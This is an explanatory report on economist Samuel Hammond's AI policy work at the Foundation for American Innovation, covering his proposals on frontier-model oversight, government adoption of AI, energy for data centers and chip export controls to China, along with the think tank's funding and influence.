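# Samuel Hammond's AI policy work at the Foundation for American Innovation

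## Hammond's role at FAI and how the institute works

Samuel Hammond is a Canadian economist who directs work on advanced AI at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a center-right technology think tank in Washington. Since 2023 he has filed comments with federal agencies, testified to Congress and written essays about AI. His work covers how the US government should oversee frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models available), how it should use AI itself, where the electricity for AI will come from, and which chips American firms may sell to China. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 addresses many of the same subjects. It is hard to judge how much of the plan came from Hammond and his colleagues without knowing what job he held at the time, what kind of organization FAI is, and how think tanks get their ideas into government.

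### From social policy to AI

Hammond researched welfare programs before turning to AI. FAI's staff page, *Samuel Hammond*, lists three earlier posts: economist for the Government of Canada, specializing in regional development; graduate research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University; and director of social policy at the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank where he remains a senior fellow. He studied economics at Saint Mary's University, Carleton University and George Mason.

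At Niskanen he co-wrote "The Conservative Case for a Child Allowance", published in early 2021 with a large pink fetus on the cover. According to RealClearBooks' *The Most Interesting Think Tank In American Politics* (2023), the paper argued that cash payments to parents would strengthen families and marriage, reduce abortions and help the economy. It defended a policy more familiar on the left on conservative grounds, and Hammond later took a similar approach to government oversight of AI.

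He was a senior economist at FAI by mid-2023, according to FAI's *Quarterly Activities Update, Q2 2023*, and had already sent one comment on AI accountability to a federal agency. By early 2025 he was chief economist, according to TBPN Digest's *Foundation for American Innovation economist Samuel Hammond* (2025), which summarized an April interview. FAI's *Quarterly Update Q4 2025* and *Quarterly Update Q1 2026* both name Sophia Brown-Heidenreich as director of AI policy. FAI's *Quarterly Update Q2 2026* is the first to list Hammond as both director of AI policy and chief economist. So he wrote his advice on the Action Plan as the institute's economist, about a year before he ran its AI program.

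He also works with people whose main concern is AI safety. MATS is a program that pairs newer researchers with established ones, and its page *Samuel Hammond* lists him as a mentor under policy, forecasting and the effects of AI on society.

### An institute that takes no position

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) began in Silicon Valley in 2014 as Lincoln Labs and later became the Lincoln Network. It took its present name in April 2023, the same month it started its AI policy program. FAI describes its purpose as bringing innovators and policymakers closer together by teaching officials about technology and founders about how government works. Its office is now a short walk from the Capitol.

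FAI grew fast in 2025. Its president, Zach Graves, reported at the end of the year that headcount had nearly tripled and staff had published more than 300 pieces of research and commentary. He wrote that FAI was becoming the center-right's "primary vehicle" for shaping the country's technological and industrial future. A few months earlier, Inc. magazine had profiled it as a "Rave-Throwing Think Tank" shaping the tech right, the Silicon Valley founders and investors who have moved toward the Republican Party. FAI's *Quarterly Update Q3 2025* recommends the article and calls its title suitable.

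FAI has what it calls an open voice policy, whereas many think tanks expect their staff to take the same positions in public. FAI's staff may hold their own views, endorse positions, talk to the press and disagree with each other openly, as long as this is consistent with its work, values and mission. FAI itself generally takes no position, so a comment that Hammond signs is his own view, or his and his co-signers'. In the first half of 2026, for example, FAI staff responded twice to AI contract terms proposed by the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency. Dean Ball, then a senior fellow, sent comments under his own name, and Hammond joined five colleagues in another set.

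The separation is less clear in FAI's reports to its supporters. Each quarterly update has a passage on impact, where Graves lists bills, orders and agency decisions that moved in a direction some FAI scholar had recommended, so individual opinions become part of the institute's record. The usual wording is that a policy "reflects" a scholar's argument or is "in line with" it, which shows that the outcome matched the advice but leaves open whether the advice had any effect.

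FAI is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. Donors can deduct their gifts, and in return the law limits how much FAI can lobby. In March 2026 FAI launched FAI Action, a legally separate sister organization under section 501(c)(4), to do legislative advocacy and lobbying on energy and AI. Donors to FAI Action get no charitable deduction. Hammond's research, comments and essays are part of the charity's work, not FAI Action's.

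### How advice reaches the government

Hammond discussed why American officials take policy from outside groups in *Think Tanks Have Defeated Democracy* (2026), an essay for Palladium magazine. He argued that Canadian parties have active members and do most of their own policy work, while civil service reform and primary elections have weakened parties in the United States. Members of Congress have small staff budgets, he wrote, so they turn to whichever outside group shares their philosophy for legislation, messaging and contacts.

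The most formal way to contribute to an agency's policy is to answer a request for information (RFI). An agency that is preparing a policy publishes a notice with a list of topics and a deadline, and anyone may submit a reply, called a comment. The RFI that matters most for Hammond's influence followed from an executive order. On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on safe and trustworthy AI. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made it US policy to sustain and enhance American dominance in AI. The order assigned an action plan to the president's assistant for science and technology, the adviser for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser. The same officials had to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order, according to the text that CustomsMobile reproduces.

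The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, was mainly responsible for drafting the plan. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information* (2025), published on OSTP's behalf on February 6, asked for the highest-priority actions for the plan. It listed about twenty possible subjects, including chips, data centers, energy, procurement, safety standards and export controls. Each person or institution could submit one comment of up to 15 pages by March 15, and the notice encouraged concrete proposals.

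Every comment also had to state that the government could reuse its contents in the plan "without attribution", which makes influence difficult to trace. An official could copy one of Hammond's proposals without mentioning him, but could also have found the same idea in someone else's comment or held it for years. A resemblance between a comment and the finished plan is some evidence of influence, but not strong evidence on its own.

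Think tank staff can testify to Congress in writing or at a hearing, where a committee may invite them to appear and members can ask questions. In the spring of 2023, Hammond submitted written testimony asking the subcommittees that fund the Commerce Department for money for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. FAI also briefs congressional staff, which leaves less of a public record. That same spring, FAI and two partner groups held a closed roundtable on AI for senior congressional aides and an open session on AI tools for Congress. FAI also briefed the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party before a hearing. It has since added training, including an eight-week AI fellowship for conservative policy staff.

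People also move between the institute and the government. Michael Kratsios, a former US chief technology officer, joined FAI's board in May 2023 and became director of OSTP in 2025. Dean Ball also worked at OSTP that year, and in 2026 he left for OpenAI but kept a non-resident post at FAI. Hammond's own essay suggests that such ties matter more now. Trump claims direct control over the whole executive branch, so political appointees make more of the important decisions, and Hammond thinks the older channels through the expert communities around each agency have closed. If that is right, a comment has the most effect when an appointee already wants to read it.

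Hammond also refers throughout his work to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until mid-2025. CAISI tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements with companies. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in the second quarter of 2026, which by FAI's count brought in all five leading American developers. CAISI also issues RFIs, and three FAI research fellows answered one on the security of AI agents in early 2026.

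Agencies other than CAISI also work in this field. A mid-2026 executive order created a voluntary framework under which developers may show certain models to the government up to 30 days before release. The order's section on frontier models gives instructions to the Treasury, the Pentagon through the National Security Agency, and the Department of Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency (Federal Register, 2026).

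### Who pays for the work

FAI publishes a long list of supporters without saying how much each one gave. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as the venture capital firm a16z (Andreessen Horowitz) and the chip designer Qualcomm. The list mixes corporate supporters with event sponsors, so some of these firms may only have sponsored an event. The philanthropies include conservative foundations, such as the Lynde and Harry Bradley Foundation and the Sarah Scaife Foundation, and two major funders of work on the risks of advanced AI, Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. These donors have conflicting aims. For example, a16z has fought many of the AI regulations promoted by groups that Coefficient Giving has funded.

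FAI accepts nothing from foreign governments. It also refuses gifts from anyone with substantial ties to countries the US lists as foreign adversaries, including China.

Of FAI's donors, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has the clearest link to the AI program. Under its old name, it recommended $552,500 in *Foundation for American Innovation AI Safety Policy Advocacy* and another $423,500 in *Foundation for American Innovation Exit Grant*. Both grants were for policy research and advocacy "intended to improve AI safety". Exit grants usually end a funder's support. Some larger sums were not for AI work. The Packard Foundation's *The Foundation for American Innovation* records $1.7 million in 2025 for a project on reforming the federal government, and the Hewlett Foundation's *Foundation for American Innovation* describes work to modernize Congress.

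FAI's funding has drawn at least one published complaint, in the conservative Daily Signal. After Anthropic asked FAI and two other organizations for feedback on how its model Claude handles political subjects, Lucas (2026) objected in *AI Claims Political Neutrality* that the three groups had taken significant money from left-leaning donors. For FAI, he cited Packard, Hewlett and the two grants from Coefficient Giving, whose main backer, Dustin Moskovitz, is a large Democratic donor. He also reported that Bradley and Scaife had each given FAI more than $300,000 a year in 2023 and 2024.

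Graves replied that no single funder provides more than 10% of FAI's revenue and that AI policy divides both parties internally. He added that FAI's work shapes its funders' thinking, "not the other way around". The 10% figure answers the worry about dependence on Packard or Moskovitz. It does little to rule out dependence on AI companies, since several firms with similar interests could each stay below the limit and still matter a good deal together. Lucas did not press that point, although it bears more directly on Hammond's work than the party loyalties of foundations do. In early 2026, for example, FAI's general counsel and a colleague filed a court brief in support of Anthropic, which had sued the Department of War. Their argument that every American company deserves the process Congress laid down before the government shuts it out of contracts could be sincere and also suit a donor.

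Hammond is more critical of this kind of funding than Lucas is. In his Palladium essay, he describes a few foundations and wealthy donors who sustain most advocacy groups, coordinate informally and never have to face voters. When the interviewer in the Capital Research Center's *A conversation with the Foundation for American Innovation's Samuel Hammond* (2026) asked whether philanthropy deserved the blame, he answered, "There's no one else to blame." He makes no exception for the center-right, and FAI itself fits much of his description.

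### The change to "Super Intelligence"

On November 2, 2026, FAI renamed its AI policy program Super Intelligence Policy. Hammond signed the announcement, *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, as the program's director. He wanted a name for frontier models alone, because "artificial intelligence" also covers chess engines and spam filters. He defines super intelligence as "highly persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts along multiple dimensions" and that may soon surpass people in every cognitive domain.

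Hammond sets a lower bar for superintelligence than most writers on AI risk, who have mostly kept the word for systems that far outperform humans at nearly everything. His definition requires only that a system beat experts in several respects. He says that today's models already qualify by any commonsense standard because they work in large teams for weeks, find software flaws that people had missed for decades, and make new contributions to science. He reserves "true Super Intelligence" for a later stage, which he connects with AI that automates its own research.

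He also gives a reason that is mainly about policy. The technology is still a deep neural network trained on a lot of data, but he borrows from the physicist Philip Anderson the idea that enough additional quantity produces new properties, which need new concepts. He thinks lawmakers would be making a category mistake if they treated frontier models as a continuation of the last decade's arguments over social media algorithms. His examples of the new problems include AI agents with hidden loyalties inside government systems, threats to public-key encryption, and the difficulty of writing a law on humanoid robots that does not also cover a Roomba.

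The new name came a month after President Trump used the same words officially. On October 4 he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal work on AI. Trump had been trying to rebrand AI as "super intelligence", according to the Associated Press report in Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and Scott Kupor, the federal personnel director, who was a featured guest at FAI's gala the previous November. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

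Hammond's announcement does not mention the task force, and the order of events alone does not show that FAI or the White House influenced the other. Trump uses the term as a new name for AI in general, whereas Hammond advised this and any future administration not to apply it to "any old algorithm". In a postscript, he compared the change to the Gulf of America and offered a browser extension that replaces "AI" with "SI" on every web page.

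## Federal oversight of frontier AI and the government's own use of AI

Much of Hammond's work on AI is about state capacity, a government's ability to find out what is happening, decide what to do and carry it out. He expects advanced AI to strain that ability. Officials may learn what the leading developers have built only after it is in use, and people using AI may overwhelm agencies that still work by hand. Since 2023 he has therefore argued that the government must be able to see what frontier developers are building and must adopt AI as fast as the private sector does. He has since rewritten the first demand but hardly changed the second.

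### 2023: oversight by computing power

In June 2023, Hammond submitted *NTIA Comment on AI Accountability Policy* to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that was asking how to hold AI systems accountable. He objected that the agency's definition of an "AI system" covered almost any software that produces an output. He wanted officials to distinguish narrow AI, including simple rule-based automation, from general AI that can reason about many subjects.

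One of his examples was the IRS's software for auditing people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. The software picks their returns because fixed rules can check them, and the audits fall disproportionately on Black single mothers. A more general system could also read the complicated returns of the rich, so more capable AI might reduce this bias. Hammond thought existing law could handle the models of 2023. He argued that licensing and compulsory safety audits should wait for much more powerful models, and that strict rules on current products might even push investors toward building those models sooner.

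A month later he responded to an OSTP request for ideas on a national AI strategy with *Developing a National AI Strategy* (2023), which proposed that companies register very large training runs in advance with a coordinating agency. The agency would oversee external safety audits and tests of the models. Hammond suggested that it might also inspect companies' security, order them to move sensitive research into secured facilities, and compel competitors to share safety information where antitrust law would otherwise forbid it.

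Hammond thought that if AGI came within reach, it might become prudent for the leading developers to form a joint research venture modeled on the Manhattan Project or the physics laboratory CERN. He expected this to stop the race between them and reduce the risk of a runaway monopoly by one firm. He also quoted an OpenAI statement that raised the idea of limiting how much frontier capability grows each year.

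The trigger for registration was the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Hammond put PaLM, Google's largest model of 2022, at 2.5 × 10^24 operations and GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, at about 10^25. He proposed a threshold of 10^26:

- 10^26 ÷ (2.5 × 10^24) = 40 times PaLM
- 10^26 ÷ 10^25 = 10 times GPT-4

By these figures, the rule would have applied to the next generation of models but not to these two. Training costs would also keep the number of registrants small. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train and GPT-4 more than $100 million, and Hammond expected the next doubling in performance to cost 10 to 100 times more.

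President Biden's executive order that October used the same threshold and relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defense. Hammond backed this part of the order in *White House Policy on AI* (2023), his December testimony to a House Oversight subcommittee. He granted that using the Act might be controversial but thought the risks to national security justified it.

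He also told the subcommittee that 10^26 was roughly 100 times above GPT-4, although in July he had said ten times. The December figure is probably a slip, because it would mean that GPT-4 used about 10^24 operations, fewer than he had given for the older PaLM.

### 2025: oversight by capability

Hammond asked for less in his comment on the Action Plan, which the Foundation for American Innovation published in March 2025. He supported the AI Safety Institute's voluntary testing and wanted it to cover foreign models with downloadable weights, such as those from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He also proposed an AI Operations Center, a "situational awareness" room that would follow frontier developments around the clock. A senior member of the National Security Council staff would set it up with the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and the Office of the Director of National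 Intelligence. The government would use Section 705 of the Defense Production Act to require companies to provide current information.

He also wanted to bring back the disclosure rule from Biden's order, which Trump had revoked, but base it on a model's measured capability. The institute and the national laboratories would develop tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The rule could then, for example, require developers to disclose information only when a model significantly advanced the state of the art.

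Hammond saw the weakness of compute thresholds from the start. He told the NTIA that falling training costs would make them obsolete, and told Congress that dangerous abilities do not always increase with scale. By 2025, developers were also getting large gains from reinforcement learning after the main training run, which made the size of that run a poorer guide to a model's abilities.

The new capability trigger suits advance registration badly, because a company can estimate its computing needs before it builds a model but cannot test the model's capabilities until it exists. Hammond kept wording that covers companies "demonstrating an intent to develop" such models, without explaining how officials would recognize the intent. A rule limited to models that advance the state of the art could also miss a second company that only matches the leader, even if its model is just as dangerous.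 Lawmakers were still struggling with the definition in August 2026, when the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warned that a broad one would burden relatively benign models.

In 2025, Hammond still supported compulsory disclosure by a few companies, but he dropped the external audits, powerful coordinating agency and joint venture he had proposed in 2023. He also no longer suggested slowing down, and wrote that second place in AI was "simply not an option". Some of these changes may reflect his audience, since he was writing to Biden's OSTP in 2023 and to Trump's in 2025.

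Hammond still did not want to rely on companies' goodwill. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* (2025), written the day after the plan came out, he credited the top developers with reporting incidents voluntarily, but said that omitting or delaying relevant information "shouldn't even be an option" for them.

### Objections to his oversight proposals

Adam Thierer argues in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for central management or even public ownership of the technology, in the name of safety, security or jobs. His case against government control is a serious objection to the joint venture Hammond proposed in 2023, but it has less force against a disclosure rule. In his 2023 testimony, Hammond defended such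 a rule by arguing that a high threshold singles out the few companies trying to build AGI and leaves most AI research alone, roughly the opposite of the European Union's AI Act.

Reporting rules can still expand after they are adopted, and Hammond worried about this with a related part of Biden's order, which required cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained very large models. He asked Congress to make sure the requirement stayed lawful, imposed little burden, and did not spread to other uses. Those limits depend on Congress paying attention for years.

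Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution wants more binding rules than Hammond does, and she wants them to address different harms. She testified beside him in September 2025, at the hearing recorded in the House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025). She asked for human oversight, disclosures and independent audits of automated decisions, and feared that the race with China would push consumer protection aside. Her examples of harm were scams that use cloned voices and algorithms that wrongly deny people home loans. Hammond had argued in 2023 that if AGI is near, concerns about bias and discrimination "pale in comparison" with preparing for it. That argument will not persuade Turner Lee, who told the committee that she is far more skeptical of AGI, and the two disagree more about how soon it will arrive than about what audits can do.

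People who accept Hammond's timelines can object that information alone does not prevent harm. His Operations Center might learn that a new model could help someone make a pathogen, but the 2025 comment would give no agency the power to block its release. Hammond calls monitoring a "prerequisite" for security, which is reasonable because officials need to know about risks to write good rules for them. However, he dropped the second step he had in 2023 without replacing it.

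### How ordinary use of AI could swamp the government

Hammond's case for government adoption is mostly about people using AI legally. He set it out most fully in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of AI* (2023), a comment to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies. The argument has four steps:

1. Public institutions are built around the cost of using them. Suing someone takes a lawyer, and finding a new drug takes years, so courts and regulators see only a fraction of the possible cases.
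2. AI lowers that cost for everyone. Agents could file and appeal requests for government records automatically, and could do the same with lawsuits or comments on proposed rules.
3. Agencies cannot expand their human staff to match. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves about 50 new drugs in a typical year, and Hammond doubted that it could handle 500, let alone 50,000.
4. Legitimate requests would then have the effect of a denial-of-service attack, in which a flood of traffic makes a website unusable.

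In March 2025 Hammond concluded that this risk is manageable "if and only if" AI spreads through the public sector as fast as through the private sector.

The "only if" is too strong, because governments can limit demand without AI by charging fees, capping the number of requests per person, restricting appeals or treating thousands of near-identical comments as one. These methods have real drawbacks, since a fee that deters an automated filer also deters a poor tenant. That is a good reason to prefer AI, but Hammond himself has proposed other remedies. In 2023 he wanted every part of the machinery of government to be open to reform, including the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make rules.

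The condition is also doubtful. An FDA with excellent AI would still have to wait for patient trial results, and Hammond accepts that drug approval would need a redesigned process. Equal rates of adoption would also leave an agency that starts behind just as far behind. The relevant test is whether each office can clear its own queue.

Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* agrees that the US government is falling behind the private sector. *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE* makes the more basic criticism that people who expect a technological singularity often predict the near future from thought experiments when they should draw on history and social science. Hammond does use history, from the printing press to the Arab Spring. But his prediction of overload rests on analogies and hypothetical numbers, and he gives no count of AI-written lawsuits or records requests.

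### The danger of perfect enforcement

Hammond also worries that a government with good AI could enforce existing laws too strictly. Most drivers usually roll slowly through stop signs. This is illegal, but legislators wrote traffic laws expecting police to catch few offenders. If every car reported every rolling stop, the same law would become oppressive even with its wording unchanged. He cites the federal recall that stopped Tesla's self-driving software from making rolling stops.

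The Tesla case supports only part of Hammond's point. It shows how a loosely enforced rule becomes strict once violations are visible, but it is weak evidence about surveillance because regulators did not use AI to watch anyone. They applied the letter of the law to software whose behavior was easy to identify and the same in every car.

In his 2023 comment to OMB, Hammond imagined cameras at farms and workplaces, with AI models checking continuously for safety violations in place of visiting inspectors. He offered this as a way for regulators to keep up, but warned that the same power could extend government surveillance. He proposed building privacy and civil liberty protections into the technology but did not describe them. In 2025 he asked for a systematic review of how existing regulation could enable mass surveillance by AI. He said the lack of a strategy on this was the one major omission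 in the Action Plan's section on free speech and American values.

### Procurement, DOGE and older regulations

Most of Hammond's practical advice on adoption concerns purchasing. He wanted the government to authorize a small number of general-purpose AI models for every agency, much as FedRAMP checks the security of cloud services so that agencies can buy them without each doing a full review of its own. In his 2025 comment, he also called for faster approval for low-risk tools, limited pilots, more use of open source AI, and a stronger rule that lets one agency rely on another's approval.

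The Federal Trade Commission has around 30 attorneys to police competition in health care, and Hammond described them reading tens of thousands of subpoenaed emails by hand. He suggested that a language model could find the worst examples of misconduct for an attorney to check. He told Congress in 2023 that the aim should be to make employees more productive, not to shrink the workforce as such.

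Cutting costs became more prominent in the Foundation for American Innovation's *An Efficiency Agenda for the Executive Branch* (2024), which Hammond counts among his papers. Published days before the presidential election, it proposed AI as one of four ways to make government cheaper, alongside reducing waste, cutting regulation and sending savings bills to Congress. The promised savings of hundreds of billions of dollars a year are for the whole agenda, so they give little indication of what AI would save. In *Dispelling Myths of AI and Efficiency* (2025), Brian Chen criticized as a myth the general hope that AI will deliver efficiency by slashing programs, detecting fraud and automating federal jobs.

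In March 2025 Hammond wanted the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, to drive AI adoption with OSTP, OMB and the agencies' chief information officers. This looks like his worst practical judgment on the subject. According to Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption*, the mass firings removed technical staff who had spent years overcoming resistance to modernization, and the government abolished 18F, a small digital services agency. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* reports that OMB kept much of what the Biden administration had built, including chief AI officers and inventories of how agencies use AI. In 2023 Hammond was unsure whether those officers would speed up adoption or slow it down.

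Late in 2025, Hammond extended the argument to the whole economy in a reply to OSTP, which had asked in September which federal regulations hold back AI (Federal Register, 2025). He wrote that spreading existing AI capabilities through the economy is essential for defending against both use and misuse of AI (Foundation for American Innovation, 2025). In July he had written that the biggest obstacles were mostly old rules that never mention AI, especially in health care, finance and education. The privacy group EPIC (2025) asked OSTP to withdraw the request, arguing that OSTP should be asking how AI harms people instead of how to speed it up.

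### Workers

Faster adoption could also displace workers, and Hammond's advice on this changed within six months. In his March 2025 comment, he compared AGI to the "China Shock", the surge of imports that eliminated up to two million American manufacturing jobs. He asked the Labor Department to open its services for dislocated workers to people in occupations at high risk of automation, fund experiments in AI-assisted retraining, and collect better data on layoffs.

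At the September hearing, he told members that federal retraining programs "tend to not work very well" and that the government already had 46 employment and training programs. He now preferred on-the-job training and fewer licensing requirements for people changing occupations. The two positions are compatible if the experiments were meant to find something better, but he did not mention the experiments at the hearing.

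### His forecasts and the 2026 debate

Hammond's proposals depend on powerful AI arriving soon. On July 24, 2025, he wrote that "extremely powerful, autonomous AI systems" were plausible within 18 months, or by January 2027, with immediate risks in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. His cybersecurity forecast came true about nine months early, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the model's cyber capabilities unprecedented and credits the announcement with a remarkable shift in policy debate, especially among Trump officials who had spent months dismissing such risks.

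His testimony that September is a better test, because "plausible" is a cautious word. He cited METR, a research organization that measures AI agents by how long their tasks would take a person. GPT-5 could handle tasks of two hours and 17 minutes, and METR had found that this length doubled every four to seven months. Two doublings give just over nine hours, so Hammond expected agents to handle a full workday's task between about May and November 2026. He was right, and agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

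Hammond's timeline for mathematics was too early. He thought superintelligent AI mathematicians were plausible by the end of 2025, but most of the major results came in the second half of 2026. That November, he wrote that frontier models make discoveries worthy of a Fields Medal, the highest honor in mathematics, in an afternoon for a few hundred dollars.

These forecasts proved correct, which strengthens his case for monitoring. If a company's announcement could change the White House's view so quickly, officials had probably not been following frontier AI the way he recommended.

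In 2026 Congress considered whether to make oversight compulsory and whether to override state AI laws. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would do both. Bullock judged it the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but harmful overall because it would override so many state laws. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argued that no override would succeed without support from both parties. Obernolte and Trahan then introduced the FRONTIER Act, with rules on transparency, oversight and incident reporting, according to *Congress Needs an AI Framework Now* (2026), a Fortune commentary from a group that campaigns for AI safety laws.

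By November, the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) described Congress as choosing between two possible alliances, one to limit the pace of AI and one to speed its adoption. Hammond is closer to the second, although he also wants mandatory disclosure.

Hammond made his clearest statement on state AI laws in July 2025, after the debate over a proposed moratorium on them. The Action Plan directed agencies to limit AI funding for states with hostile rules, and he called this "a reasonable incentive" against a regulatory patchwork. He was supporting financial pressure, a milder measure than a federal override. He did not discuss state laws at the September hearing, where the head of a technology trade group wanted a ten-year pause on enforcing them and Turner Lee defended the states as places to experiment with consumer protection.

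Hammond's colleague Dean Ball has been more specific about federal law. In *Be It Enacted*, Ball proposed requiring transparency from frontier developers and leaving accountability mainly to the existing common law of liability. In his November 2026 announcement, Hammond takes no position on state laws, mandatory oversight or slowing development, although he calls the governance of superintelligence "perhaps the most important policy question of our time".

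## Energy, computing power and chip exports to China

Hammond believes the United States leads China in AI mainly because it has more and better chips, while China has the advantage in electricity. In September 2025 he wrote in City Journal that the United States held nearly 75% of the world's AI supercomputing resources. He called the lead "tenuous at best", because most of the computing capacity for the 2030s had not been built yet and China might build it faster. He therefore wants Washington to remove barriers to construction at home and to keep the best chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. In his view, export controls only delay China, and the delay helps little if American data centers cannot get power.

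### The 429-gigawatt comparison

In the Foundation for American Innovation's March 2025 comment, Hammond wrote that China had added a record 429 gigawatts of "net new energy generation" in 2024, a 21% rise. He added that total American electricity generation had barely grown since 2008.

These figures measure different things. The Chinese one is capacity, the most that power plants can produce at a given moment. The American one is the energy that plants actually produce over a year, usually given in terawatt-hours (TWh). A solar farm and a nuclear plant can have the same capacity and very different output. If the solar farm averages 20% of its maximum and the nuclear plant 90%, a year's production is:

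- 1 GW of solar: 1 × 8,760 hours × 0.2 = about 1.8 TWh
- 1 GW of nuclear: 1 × 8,760 hours × 0.9 = about 7.9 TWh

Flat generation is also weak evidence that a country cannot build. Power plants produce what customers use, so output stays level when demand does. The 21% is doubtful too, since it implies that China began the year with about 2,040 GW (429 ÷ 0.21), a total Hammond does not give. In City Journal, he correctly called the 429 GW "generation capacity" and left out the percentage.

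A fair comparison would use the same unit for Chinese and American additions. It would probably still favor his argument, because 429 GW is a lot to add in a year. Even at a fifth of full output, it could run 17 data center clusters of 5 GW each.

### Federal land and environmental exemptions

Hammond proposed "Special Compute Zones", areas of federal land where the government would speed up construction of computing clusters of 5 GW or more. He wanted Trump to create them through an executive order that would replace a Biden order on AI infrastructure and drop its requirements for clean energy and carbon capture.

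Most of his other energy proposals concern environmental law. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the effects of major projects before approving them. Hammond asked for AI data centers and the power sources beside them to receive categorical exclusions, which spare whole classes of project from detailed study. He also proposed that agencies write broad reviews covering many data centers at once. He wanted national security exemptions from NEPA, the Endangered Species Act, the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act.

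He also proposed using emergency powers. The government would use the Defense Production Act to speed up the manufacture of data center components and support loans for new power plants, and the president's national emergency powers to help the Pentagon build its own secure data centers. A "Data Center Czar" would coordinate the work.

The categorical exclusions suit the largest projects poorly because they are meant for actions that normally have no significant effect on the environment, which is hard to claim for a 5 GW cluster with its own power plants. Federal exemptions would also leave much of the electricity grid unchanged, since regional transmission organizations and state utility commissions control many of the decisions. A site with its own generators avoids some of the delay from those decisions, which is a good reason to put power and computing in the same place.

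Thomas Hochman, FAI's director of energy and infrastructure, has done much more detailed work on permits than Hammond. According to FAI, in the third quarter of 2025 he testified to the House Natural Resources Committee on permitting bills and co-led a coalition letter supporting one of them, the SPEED Act. He also argued that NEPA should not cover projects whose only federal involvement is modest financial help. FAI reported in 2026 that his later work with Pavan Venkatakrishnan contributed to the FREEDOM Act, a bipartisan bill that would let developers sue over unreasonable delays and limit the government's power to cancel permits.

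### How China builds

Hammond returned to the comparison in *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, which he wrote with Farrell Gregory, a non-resident fellow at FAI, and published in *American Affairs* in summer 2026. They argue that China regulates algorithms closely but subsidizes and organizes physical construction, while the United States does roughly the reverse.

Beijing sets the direction and makes provinces compete. A national AI fund of 60 billion yuan, about $8.2 billion, requires provinces to contribute their own money. Local officials win promotion by delivering visible results, so they copy whatever works elsewhere and try to outbid each other. Many cities issue vouchers that cover 30 to 60% of the cost of renting computing power for training. A standard voucher is worth $140,000 to $200,000, but Hangzhou has offered up to $1.1 million.

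The central government does more of the planning for data centers itself. Its "Eastern Data, Western Computing" program, begun in 2022, sends computing work from coastal cities to western provinces with cheap power and land. Guizhou, a poor, mountainous province with plenty of hydroelectricity, has more than fifty data centers. The local power bureau built five substations and 130 dedicated transmission lines for one cluster, and was building another substation to add 4 GW. Gregory and Hammond write that comparable American projects can wait up to a decade for permits, environmental reviews and grid connections.

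Guizhou is also good evidence that electricity alone is not enough. Its data centers together have about as much computing capacity as 47,000 Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a quarter of what xAI controls at a single site in Memphis. Gregory and Hammond attribute China's shortage of computing capacity partly to export controls and partly to American companies' stronger belief in scale. They also acknowledge waste. Xi Jinping has publicly asked whether every province needs to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles.

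The essay complicates Hammond's case for chip controls. In 2025 he expected the distribution of computing power to be an increasingly good proxy for geopolitical power. In the essay, he and Gregory say that China's skill at putting AI into factories and machines could offset America's lead in frontier AI. Export controls do less to counter that skill, because a factory may need only a cheap model that is good enough.

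### Enforcing the chip rules

Hammond says in his 2025 comment that the export controls failed to keep frontier AI capabilities from China, but also that China might already be ahead if the controls had not existed. Both can be true if the controls reduced China's total supply of chips but its best laboratories still got enough.

Hammond blamed weak enforcement by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which had two in-house Mandarin speakers, two inspection officers for all of China and one for Southeast Asia. He asked for about $25 million a year for five years to replace the bureau's outdated technology, and for more inspectors and technical staff. He also proposed requiring distributors to use approved shipping companies that report suspicious buyers, and giving whistleblowers a share of any fines. He wrote in City Journal that the hardware seized in a single smuggling case is typically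 worth more than BIS spends on enforcement in a year. He also cited an estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist that smuggling provided about 10% of China's AI training capacity in 2024, and possibly as much as 40%.

The comment also proposed controls on two more Nvidia chips, the H20 and B20. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay within the existing limits, but its fast memory makes it good at inference, which means running a finished model. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 need a lot of inference, so Hammond thought the limits missed an increasingly important use.

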